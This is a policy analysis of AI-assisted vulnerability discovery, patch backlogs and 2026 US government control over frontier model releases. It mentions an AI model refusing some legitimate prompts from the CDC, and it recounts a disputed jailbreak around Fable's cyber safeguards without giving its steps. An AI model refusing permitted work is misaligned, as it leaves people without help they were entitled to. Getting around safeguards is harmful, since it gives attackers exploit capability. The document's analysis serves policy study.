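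*Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) gives the counts for all severities on 22 May. Comparing them with the 2 November counts in Anthropic (2026) makes it possible to measure progress.

| Open-source scanning, all severities | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
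| Patched as a share of reported | 6% | 12% |

Between those dates, Anthropic's reports grew by about 21 a day and known patches by about 3 a day. At that pace, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the 4,458 reports without a known patch, even if Anthropic sent no more. In May, Anthropic could fairly say that most reports were too recent to judge. By November, all 1,596 of those earlier reports were more than five months old. Even if all 629 patches were for those reports, they would cover only 39% of them.

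These numbers overstate the danger in some ways. A candidate is any crash Claude produced or flaw it suspected, and 3,225 of the 5,087 reports went to maintainers without an outside check, so some reports in the backlog need no patch. Anthropic may also miss fixes that maintainers made quietly. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the company lowered some totals in November after finding that many of its reports duplicated one another.

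*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, counts only 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings, up from 202 in September. Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reported the September figure. The number of patches on Anthropic's dashboard rose from 421 to 629 over roughly the same two months, so the ledger seems to miss most of the recent patches. Anthropic withholds details of a finding until its disclosure period ends, which may explain part of the difference. The dashboard is probably the better guide to patches, though Anthropic hasn't reconciled the two counts and outsiders can't check most of the entries. On either count, most reported flaws have no known fix.

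VulnCheck's criticism of the quality of the findings is stronger. Anthropic says that outside firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, but that rate includes duplicates of known bugs and bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, have assessed 25 of 34 reports from a scanner that Anthropic offers to open-source projects. They decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities and 6 were of low severity. Curl may not be typical, but *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports a wider pattern. Of the findings that both Claude and maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that highly. Volunteers who have to check overrated reports will take longer to fix the urgent flaws.

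Organisations that own their code and employ programmers fix flaws much faster, without having to persuade strangers to do unpaid work. Business customers of Claude Security, Anthropic's scanning product, patched more than 2,100 flaws in the product's first three weeks. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports that Anthropic closed more than 18,000 in its own systems.

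Even a well-staffed company can patch only so fast. Cloudflare spoke to security teams that now aim to install a fix within two hours of a flaw's publication. If the tests for side effects take a day, a team can meet that target only by skipping them. When Cloudflare let the model write some patches, a few fixed the original bug but broke something else the code depended on. Cloudflare argues for designs that limit what an intruder can do with a flaw, such as filters in front of an application and isolation between its parts, so that a slow patch matters less.

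*Policy Pulse* (2026) reports that about 20 founding members, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, launched a body called Akrites on 25 June. It gives critical open-source projects a shared team for responding to security reports and a single process for disclosing vulnerabilities.

### What a patch tells attackers

A patch closes a flaw on the machines that install it, but it also shows attackers where the flaw was. An attacker can compare the old version of a program with the new one, see which lines changed and work out what the old lines allowed. For example, a fix for the FFmpeg flaw described earlier might be a line that stops the slice counter before it reaches 65,535. Anyone reading that line would know which part of the program to attack and what number to try.

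Once a patch reveals a flaw, an attacker no longer has to search a large program for it, but still has to turn it into an exploit. Mythos Preview stood out from earlier models at this step, so patches will help attackers more once they have a comparable model. In open-source projects, the changed code is usually public as soon as the maintainer adds it, sometimes before users can download a finished update.

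The software industry's disclosure rules try to give users time to install patches. A researcher who finds a flaw usually tells the maker privately and publishes the details after 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner. The delay holds back the researcher's explanation, but it can't hide the patch. A 90-day wait would use up three quarters of a four-month head start. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* keeps the 90-day deadline for flaws reported before 2027 and sets new timelines after that. EconoTimes reports that the new deadline for serious flaws is 30 days. A shorter deadline puts more pressure on maintainers, but if they can't keep up, researchers will publish flaws that haven't been fixed.

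Installing the patch is often the slowest step. Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* notes that organisations have for years taken weeks or months to install patches once they are released. One of the most serious flaws Mythos Preview found was in wolfSSL, a cryptography library on billions of devices. It would have let an attacker forge the certificate a browser uses to check that it has reached a real bank. The library's maintainers have fixed the flaw, but wolfSSL runs inside other companies' products, so each manufacturer has to include the new version in an update that the owner then installs.

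Attackers have so far made little visible use of these discoveries. VulnCheck tracked 442 published flaws that it credits to Anthropic and found evidence that attackers had exploited two, including a critical flaw in the publishing software Ghost that let a stranger read a site's database. That is less than 0.5% of the flaws, while Just Security puts the historical share at 5–6%. The low figure could mean that patches arrived in time, or that most of the flaws were never much use to an attacker. It could also be too early to tell, because many of the flaws became public only recently and victims don't always learn how an intruder got in.

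### How long the head start lasts

Attackers gain most when an open-weight model catches up with the best closed ones, because nobody can switch it off or keep safeguards on it. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models are about 4 months behind in 2026. In July 2026, the AI Security Institute estimated a gap of 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks. That range suggests an open-weight model would match Mythos Preview, announced on 7 April, between early August and early November.

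An average lag is only a rough guide to a particular model. The Institute found that Mythos Preview was above the trend for earlier models, so rivals may take longer than usual to match it. Under Anthropic's June forecast of 6 to 12 months, rivals' models would arrive between December 2026 and June 2027. Test scores can also miss differences that matter in an attack, such as whether a model can keep working toward its goal through a long series of steps.

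Defenders can get a new head start when a stronger model arrives, as vetted users did with Mythos 5 and its successors. But this mostly helps with flaws that earlier models couldn't find, and leaves open the ones that the previous model found and nobody fixed.

Distillation, which means training a model on a rival's answers, can shorten the lag because it is cheaper than developing the same abilities from scratch. Keeping Mythos Preview from the public denied competitors its answers, and Fable's classifiers now withhold most answers about exploits. But rivals can still distill ordinary coding skill from a public model, and strong coding skill seems to bring much of the cyber skill with it.

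US developers accuse Chinese ones of doing this on a large scale. In February 2026 Anthropic alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. DeepSeek had earlier denied a similar charge about OpenAI's models. Its researchers said during peer review of a 2025 *Nature* paper that their R1 model had not learned from reasoning examples produced by OpenAI's models, although its web training data might have contained some AI-written text.

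Just Security states as fact that Chinese companies have matched US frontier models within months, partly through distillation, and expects restrictions on Mythos to slow the process but not stop it. The number of exchanges can't show how much distillation contributed, because Chinese developers also do their own research and outsiders can't see how much the answers improved the finished models.

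Defenders can also lose their head start over a particular attacker if that attacker gains unauthorised access to the model. Just Security reports that at least one group gained such access to Mythos through one of Anthropic's vendors. The developer and every approved organisation have staff and contractors through whom an attacker could get in.

### A worked example with 1,000 flaws

In this hypothetical example, defenders find 1,000 real flaws on the first day of a head start, and attackers can find all of them once they have a comparable model. A flaw is closed once users have installed the fix. Users close half of the remaining flaws each month at the fast speed and a tenth at the slow speed.

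| Patching speed | Still open if attackers catch up after 4 months | Still open after 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 63 | 8 |
| Slow | 656 | 478 |
| Fast, after a two-month wait for checking | 250 | 31 |
| Slow, after a two-month wait for checking | 810 | 590 |

At the slow patching rate, 1,000 × 0.9⁴ = 656 flaws remain after four months. Keeping attackers out for three more months would give defenders time to fix another 178 at that rate. Fast patching would fix 593 more than slow patching within the original four months. Spending money on faster repairs would therefore improve safety more than extending the restriction, unless the extension were very long.

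The two-month wait represents the queue for Anthropic's reviewers. At the slow speed, removing the wait saves 154 flaws after four months, nearly as many as the three extra months of secrecy do.

Firefox probably did better than the fast case, but open-source software as a whole seems to have done worse than the slow case, which would close 34% of flaws in four months. In November, nearly seven months after Glasswing began, maintainers had patched 12% of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them, and many users would not yet have installed those patches. The comparison is a little unfair to the maintainers, because they received many of the reports late in the period.

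At the historical rate of 5–6%, attackers would exploit 33 to 39 of the 656 open flaws in the slow case, and 3 or 4 of the 63 in the fast case. But that rate dates from when writing an exploit took scarce expert labour. Mythos Preview's main advance was to make exploits easier to write, so the rate may be too low for attackers who have a similar model.

### Defenders outside the programmes

The argument against a selective programme is that it protects those who were already best protected. Just Security says schools, hospitals and utilities can't afford the best defences or replace old systems that have no patches. It expects many of them to move to services run by the few large companies with early access. If wide release gave these organisations the same tools, the argument goes, they could find their own weaknesses without waiting for a supplier.

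How much an organisation gains from first access depends on what it can do with the flaws it finds. A small hospital's scanners, records systems and door locks run on software written by other companies. If a model finds a flaw in the scanner software, the hospital usually can't repair it and has to ask the manufacturer. It would gain more from installing updates promptly and from the basic measures Anthropic recommended in May: stricter default settings, multi-factor logins and detailed logs. These measures improve security without depending on any particular patch. Public models can already help with much of this.

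Volunteer maintainers can change the code but have no spare time. Giving them a better tool for finding flaws would add to a backlog of reported flaws that some of them have asked Anthropic to reduce. They would benefit from a model that reliably tests and repairs code, or from paid help. The curl project's experience suggests that unchecked findings can take up more of a maintainer's time than they are worth.

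Wide access most helps the many companies that write their own software and employ people to fix it but are too small for a partner list. The best evidence is the 2,100 patches that Claude Security customers made in its first three weeks using Opus 4.7, a model on general sale. They fixed more flaws than the open-source programme is known to have fixed by November. This shows that a weaker model can help fix many flaws if the person who reads its findings can also change the code. The two groups weren't fixing comparable flaws, so we can't conclude from these numbers that Opus 4.7 made the public safer than Mythos Preview did.

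Anthropic has since moved some way towards this view by opening the lowest of its vetted tiers to smaller defenders. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports a test in which Opus 5.5 attempted multistage cyber operations 50 times at each level of access. All the attempts for an unvetted user were blocked at the first prompt, while 4 succeeded with the lowest tier and 34 with the middle tier. Because the test used attacks, it provides little evidence of how well the lowest tier handles repairs, but it suggests that Anthropic can admit many more defenders without giving all of them a model that is good at carrying out attacks.

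A fully open release would give attackers and defenders access at the same time, raising both A and D in the adapted formula. That helps the public only if users close more than half of the known flaws in time. The organisations that wide access is meant to help are often the slowest to patch, so they gain little from a head start and could lose the most from a fully open release.

Claude Security is meant to raise D alone, since its customers can't direct Mythos 5 themselves. But customers can scan only their own code, so a hospital can't scan most of the software it uses, which belongs to its suppliers.

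## How did the US government gain a say over releases in 2026?

Anthropic chose the first outside users of Mythos Preview without needing anyone's approval. Three months later, the US government was helping to decide who could use the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and when, although Congress had passed no law giving it that role. Officials used a different tool at almost every step, and only one, an export-control letter in June, legally required a company to act.

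| Date in 2026 | What happened | Instrument | Legal force over developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agree to government tests before release | Voluntary agreements | None beyond what they agreed |
| 2 June | Trump signs Executive Order 14409 | Presidential instructions to federal agencies | None |
| 12 June | Anthropic has to cut off foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and disables both for everyone | Export-control letter from the Commerce Department | Binding |
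| 26 June and after | Mythos 5 returns for a small group; the government later lifts the ban on both models | Government permission | Binding until the ban ends |
| 26 June | OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 to a small group | Government request | None |
| 8 July | OpenAI gets clearance for a broad launch | Informal clearance | None |
| By 1 August | Agencies finish the framework for reviewing models | Voluntary framework under the order | None on paper |

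### From testing agreements to an executive order

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small division of the Commerce Department, could already test some new models before the public got them. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to such tests in 2024, and that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had since followed. According to the Congressional Research Service, the 2024 agreements gave the government access to major models before and after release. They didn't require anyone to publish the results, and some frontier developers had not signed an agreement. Because the companies had joined voluntarily, CAISI couldn't use the agreements to hold a model back.

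After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, officials worked on a broader scheme. Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* describes a draft order from May under which developers would voluntarily give the government access up to 90 days before a wider release. Trump was due to sign it with technology executives present, but called off the event. The final order cut the window to 30 days. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* calls this a compromise between officials worried about national security and officials opposed to regulation.

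### What the order provides

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. Its text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), places duties on federal agencies and none on AI developers. Section 3 sets out the procedure for releases:

1. Agencies develop a classified benchmark for advanced cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
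2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is working on meets that description.
3. If the model does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together select those partners, which get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

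The benchmark measures only cyber skill, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not be covered.

The 30-day window covers only the time before partners get access, and the order doesn't limit how long partners can have the model before the public does. If a developer used the full window and then gave partners 13 days of early access, the same period OpenAI used for GPT-5.6, the public would get the model 43 days after the government. The release could be delayed by less than 43 days, because the developer could give the government the model while still running its own tests.

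The order also includes no criteria for choosing partners, as Mondaq points out, and no procedure to follow if officials decide that a model is too dangerous to release. Like most executive orders, it creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government (Section 5), so a developer who thought the NSA had wrongly classed a model as covered couldn't rely on the order in court.

Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for releasing a model. Agencies therefore can't use section 3 as the legal basis for a licence, but they keep any powers they have under other laws. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

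The order also gave the government a role in repairing software. Section 2(d) gave the Treasury 30 days to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse that AI companies and critical infrastructure operators could join voluntarily. The clearinghouse would coordinate the search for flaws so that organisations don't scan the same code, confirm which flaws are real, and decide which patches should come first. Glasswing's findings piled up at these steps, so a well-run clearinghouse could help a lot. But the Congressional Research Service reported that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for it in the 2027 budget, and warned that a federal store of sensitive details about models and threats could attract attackers.

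Another worry is that the NSA could learn of flaws through the clearinghouse and exploit them before the software's maker fixes them, which the order does not bar. The Treasury had to consult the NSA in forming the clearinghouse, and the agency kept the EternalBlue flaw from Microsoft for years.

### The directive of 12 June

On 12 June, three days after Anthropic put Fable 5 on sale, the Commerce Department sent the company a letter ordering it to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had to disable both models for every customer to comply. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that Anthropic can't reliably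 sort its users by nationality. Rozenshtein also says the order was the first time the government had enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

Commerce did not publish the letter, but Bloomberg did on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes it as an "is informed" letter. Such a letter lets the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls at Commerce, tell a single company in confidence that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The requirement takes effect at once, without public consultation. The bureau had used these letters before to block sales of advanced chips to China.

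A company needs an export licence only if it is exporting something. It exports a controlled technology when it sends the technology abroad or releases it to a foreign person inside the United States. Lawyers call the second case a deemed export. Giving a French engineer at Anthropic's offices a copy of Fable's weights would fit that definition well. But ordinary users, including those abroad, receive only the model's answers, not its weights.

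Harvard Law Review calls it a considerable stretch to treat this as a release of the model's technology. The bureau explained in 2016 that merely potential access to a technology is not a release, because it doesn't reveal the technology. It has also treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. Commerce could reply that a rival can copy much of a model's ability through distillation. But the deemed-export rule excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a patient engineer can work back from it to the source code. Harvard Law Review argues that, by the same reasoning, using Fable shouldn't count as a release just because someone could distill a rival model from its answers. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests many of its members thought existing law didn't reach that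 far.

Commerce would have a better case if it treated the models' answers, rather than the models, as the controlled item. The rules define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and Rozenshtein suggests that this could include answers that help with cyberattacks. A working exploit might then count as an export when Fable sent it to someone abroad. But the letter named only the two models, not their answers. To justify a ban on all foreign use, Commerce would also have to show that Anthropic's safeguards couldn't stop the dangerous answers.

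The two provisions that Commerce cited don't settle the matter. One covers military-intelligence uses by listed countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but the letter applied to people from every foreign country, including allies, unless they were lawful US residents. The other allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. It is closer to officials' concerns, but a user's conversation would still have to count as an export. A Biden administration rule that would have put model weights on the control list was a more straightforward option, but Trump's officials had rescinded it in May 2025.

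Before the letter was public, Rozenshtein called the legal framework at least plausible on its face. Harvard Law Review, which had seen the text, called the legal backing novel and uncertain. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the directive in court on 23 June. The government has since lifted the ban, so the courts may never decide whether using a model from abroad is an export.

### The dispute over the jailbreak

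The letter contained no details of the security concern, but David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, publicly gave the government's side. Rozenshtein reports Sacks as saying that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown officials a way around Fable's safeguards, and that Anthropic refused when the administration asked it to fix the weakness or withdraw the model. Sacks said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable, and described the directive as a reluctant last resort. The partner was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised the concerns with the White House.

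Anthropic described the same jailbreak as narrow. It said the technique was essentially asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws, and that this had turned up a few minor, known flaws. Other public models, including GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. Anthropic also said that the US government had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, and that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of the model's cyber skills.

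The two sides disagreed mainly about how much the jailbreak unlocked. If it only got Fable to repair a codebase, it gave attackers little that they couldn't get from an ordinary model. But anyone who knew the technique would have had what Anthropic reserved for vetted users of Mythos 5 if it unlocked the model's full skill at writing exploits. Neither side has published the demonstration, so outsiders can't check. *The Fable Fiasco*, from the free-market think tank R Street Institute, quotes a security researcher who reviewed the findings and thought the testers had asked what any normal defender would ask. That supports Anthropic's account, but it is one person's opinion.

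The government's position was more reasonable than its critics tended to acknowledge. Anthropic had said in April that a model of this class was too dangerous for general sale without strong safeguards. An official who sincerely believed the safeguards had failed could use the same reasoning to demand that Anthropic withdraw Fable.

The remedy is harder to defend. A ban by nationality doesn't separate attackers from defenders, and this one also covered Mythos 5, which vetted organisations were using to repair their software. If the concern was that Fable could find those flaws, it also applied to GPT-5.5, but the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber skills. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also celebrated the directive as vindication for the Pentagon, which was already in a separate dispute with Anthropic. This makes the security explanation less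 convincing on its own, though it doesn't prove that officials acted to punish the company.

On 26 June the government allowed a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers to use Mythos 5 again, while Fable 5 stayed offline. It later lifted the ban on both models, after several weeks of uncertainty, according to CEPA, a think tank that works on US-European relations. CEPA argues that the episode mostly hurt defenders.

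### OpenAI's limited preview

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. It had shown the government its plans and the model's capabilities beforehand, and officials asked it to begin with a small group of partners. OpenAI agreed and told the government which organisations were taking part. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" on social media and said the company was working with the government to make the model generally available as fast as possible. On 8 July Axios reported that the Trump administration had cleared OpenAI to launch the model broadly, and OpenAI released it to the public the next day. Both Altman's post and the Axios report appear in the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

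OpenAI was responding to a request, with no known legal order requiring it to comply. It wasn't following the procedure in Executive Order 14409, because agencies still had until 1 August to build the benchmark and design the framework. But two weeks earlier, a letter from the Commerce Department had led OpenAI's main rival to disable its two newest models, and Fable 5 was still offline.

OpenAI said it didn't want this kind of process to become the long-term default, though when Trump signed the order it had called for a binding national framework with mandatory tests by CAISI before the release of the most powerful models. The Decoder notes that such tests would also favour large, well-funded companies like OpenAI. After the directive, Anthropic likewise said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent and fair process set out in law. Both companies seem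 to have objected more to the lack of rules than to the government's involvement.

### A framework that the public cannot read

The agencies finished the framework by the 1 August deadline. On 4 August, White House staff went through it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the White House did not plan to publish the framework and that only participating companies would get the details.

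Secrecy is easier to justify for the benchmark than for the framework. If the NSA's exact cyber tests were public, attackers would learn something about what the agency fears and how it works, and developers could train their models to score just below the threshold. The framework is a procedure, and Trump's order didn't classify it, though a White House official told Axios that this didn't oblige anyone to broadcast it (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026).

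Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports, citing people briefed on the meetings, that the framework covers a frontier model only if it is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. The framework reportedly doesn't clearly define "state of the art" or "national security risk", and it states that nothing in it restricts open models after release. If these reports are right, the framework differs from the order, which makes no exception for open models and uses a cyber threshold, whereas "national security risk" could cover much more than hacking.

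Excluding open models is odd on safety grounds, because a check before release matters most when nobody can withdraw the weights afterwards. Open-weight models lag behind closed ones, which reduces the risk for now. A US company with a closed model near the threshold could still avoid the review by publishing the weights, but it would give up most of its control over the model and much of its income from it.

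Outside groups have tried to get the framework's text. In September, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that a coalition from both left and right wanted it published, and that open-source developers had largely been left out of the preview. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued federal agencies for the records under the Freedom of Information Act. The government then handed over 132 pages, which revealed the framework only "very partly", according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). By early November, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had declined to produce key documents despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

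The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what the public didn't know about it, including which models it covers, who has access to the framework, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

No public change to the framework has followed, but parts of it could be replaced. On 4 October Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and gave it 120 days, until around 1 February 2027, to recommend how to oversee AI. Its recommendations could supersede some of the framework's provisions. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* reports that the force is considering mandatory incident reporting. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, officials also met several leading developers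 on 3 December to set dates for a separate voluntary accord on the companies' internal controls and outside auditors.

CAISI, meanwhile, has become less open and has stopped publishing its research. It has a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and no permanent head. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently become involved, and that staff had been asked to report informally to one of its offices. The story, carried in HeadTopics' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, puts CAISI's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Some people argue that closer ties to the White House might bring it more money, but they also make it harder for outsiders to tell technical findings from political ones.

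### How a voluntary scheme can bind

A company can legally ignore the framework, but it may have good reasons not to. One is that the threshold is secret, so a developer with a strong new model has to ask the government whether the model is covered. To get a reliable answer, it will probably have to let officials test the model, which is most of what the framework involves anyway. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* pointed out that companies that missed the August briefing might also have to decide whether to opt in without having seen the terms.

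Early access also works as a reward. Software companies and banks want strong models before their competitors and attackers get them, and under the order the government and participating developers both help choose who gets early access. Developers can propose their own customers. The government could use this influence well. Section 2(c) of the order directs it to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. Glasswing's first partner list left out these kinds of organisation. But officials could also leave out a company they dislike. In Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warns that joint selection could be used against companies in conflict with the administration.

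Then there is the memory of June. Suppose that agreeing to a request for delay costs a developer W, that refusing carries a probability q of a forced shutdown, and that a shutdown would cost S. Leaving aside reputation and principle, the developer should agree when

q × S > W

If, hypothetically, a delay costs $100 million and a shutdown costs $1 billion, the developer should agree to the delay whenever it thinks the chance of a shutdown is above 10%. Before 12 June, a company could reasonably have put that chance near zero, since the government had never used export controls in this way. After the directive it no longer could, which made later requests more persuasive even if nobody repeated the threat.

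The threat has limits, though. Rozenshtein observed that a long ban on a leading model could shake confidence in the whole US AI industry, which gave the government its own reason to settle quickly. It lifted the ban within weeks. A developer might conclude that another shutdown would be unlikely or short, which would lower both q and S.

### The charge of de facto licensing

Adam Conner, who runs technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that these steps add up to de facto licensing, meaning the government controls releases as a licensing system would, but without a law creating one. He concedes that no single step creates such a system, but says the administration now determines what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it. Rozenshtein's "kill switch" charge is somewhat different because it concerns the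 power to turn off a model after release, whereas a licence controls whether the model is released at all. The two are related, because a company that fears its model will be turned off will want to seek approval before releasing it.

In its formal answer, the administration cites section 3(c) of the order, which disclaims any mandatory licence or preclearance, and it still calls the framework voluntary. The Center for American Progress calls the June directive a stark contradiction of that disclaimer. Strictly, the directive did not contradict it, because Commerce acted under export-control law and section 3(c) limits only section 3. But this is a weak defence against a charge about what happens in practice. The "is informed" letter imposed an actual licence requirement ten days after the president had ruled out using the order to create one.

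The events of June support Conner quite well. By Sacks's own account, officials asked Anthropic to fix Fable or pull it, and Anthropic refused and then received a binding order. When officials asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, the company agreed and had clearance for a broad launch 12 days later. A developer watching both cases would conclude that it needed permission in practice, whatever the order said.

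But two cases are weak evidence of a system, especially since both came before the framework existed. Conner does not cite a case of the government blocking a release under the finished framework. The security reasons also matter. A government that believes a product on sale has become a cyber weapon will use whatever power it has, and Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. His more alarming example, in which officials secretly give one political party's national committee early access to a new model and deny it to the other's, is hypothetical. Without published criteria or a published list of partners, however, the public would have little chance of noticing such favoritism.

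Even "licensing" may be too formal a word for what happened in June. An applicant for an ordinary licence can usually read the standard, expect a decision by a set date, and appeal a refusal. Anthropic got a letter on a Friday evening that didn't explain the security concern, and then had to negotiate. This is why some critics want the government to have more formal power, not less. Conner wants Congress to give the president a clear but temporary power to restrict a model, with disclosure and court review. A House bill introduced in November would go further and make NSA review compulsory, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. It would also let a developer release its model if the government missed its deadline, a protection that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had in June.

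## Who prevails when a developer and a military disagree about use?

Months before the June directive, Anthropic and the US Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) were in a dispute over whether a developer may limit what a military customer does with its model. The department wanted to use Claude for every lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, which can kill without a person making the decision. The department then declared the company a risk to its supply chain. By the end of September 2026, two federal courts had reached opposite results under two similar statutes.

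### What each side wanted

The two sides had worked together well until then. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for the department allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

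In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the department began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services, which left his negotiators little room to compromise.

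Anthropic had a separate reason for each limit. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake could cause. On surveillance, the company argued that AI creates capabilities that existing law was not written to address. For example, an agency might lawfully hold millions of scattered records about Americans, far more than analysts could ever read. A model might combine them into a file on each person without anyone breaking the law, so a promise to stay within the law would not prevent it.

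The department objected to letting a supplier decide. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The America First Policy Institute argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a company may decline the government's business but can't expect to become part of military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, said Anthropic's leaders had told him the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. Amodei said that the military makes operational decisions and that his two exceptions concerned only broad areas of use, according to NDTV Profit's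 *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*.

The department had a good point, since a commander can't wait for a supplier to respond and voters can't remove a company's chief executive. But if Parnell's assurance was sincere, a ban on the two uses would have restricted the department little except in borderline cases, such as a system that must fire at incoming missiles faster than a person can react. In practice, the two sides therefore disagreed mostly about who would judge those cases, and whether Anthropic's limits would still apply if the law or the department's policy changed.

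### What each side could do to the other

A developer's most obvious protection is its contract, but Anthropic couldn't see the department's prompts and had no technical means of enforcing its usage policy on the department's systems. The company would probably have learned of a violation by an officer only if someone reported it.

A developer can also train a model to refuse certain requests. This doesn't require anyone to monitor use, but it can block legitimate work. In 2025, an ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Anthropic worked with the agency and its other suppliers to resolve the problem.

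Updates give the developer limited power. Once Claude is installed on the department's systems, Anthropic can't change it or shut it down. Anthropic can offer a new model, but the department and its cloud providers test it first, and the department decides whether to install it. Anthropic can also refuse to supply later models. That would hurt the department more as its old model fell behind, but Amodei had weakened the threat by offering to help the department move to another supplier.

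Anthropic had much less control over Claude in the department's systems than over Fable, which it hosts itself. When a military insists on running a model inside its own systems, the developer loses most of its control over the model before any disagreement starts.

The department could cancel its agreement and buy elsewhere. On 24 February Hegseth told Anthropic that many other vendors had never raised such concerns. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses, and threatened to designate it a supply-chain risk if it refused. He said he might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. This second threat was hard to reconcile with the first, which treated the company as a danger.

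The most powerful threat was to exclude Anthropic from other companies' work. The agreement with the department was worth at most $100 million a year on average. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least 20 times the agreement's average annual value if "multiple" means two or more. That is the company's own estimate, but more than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns after the announcement, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration.

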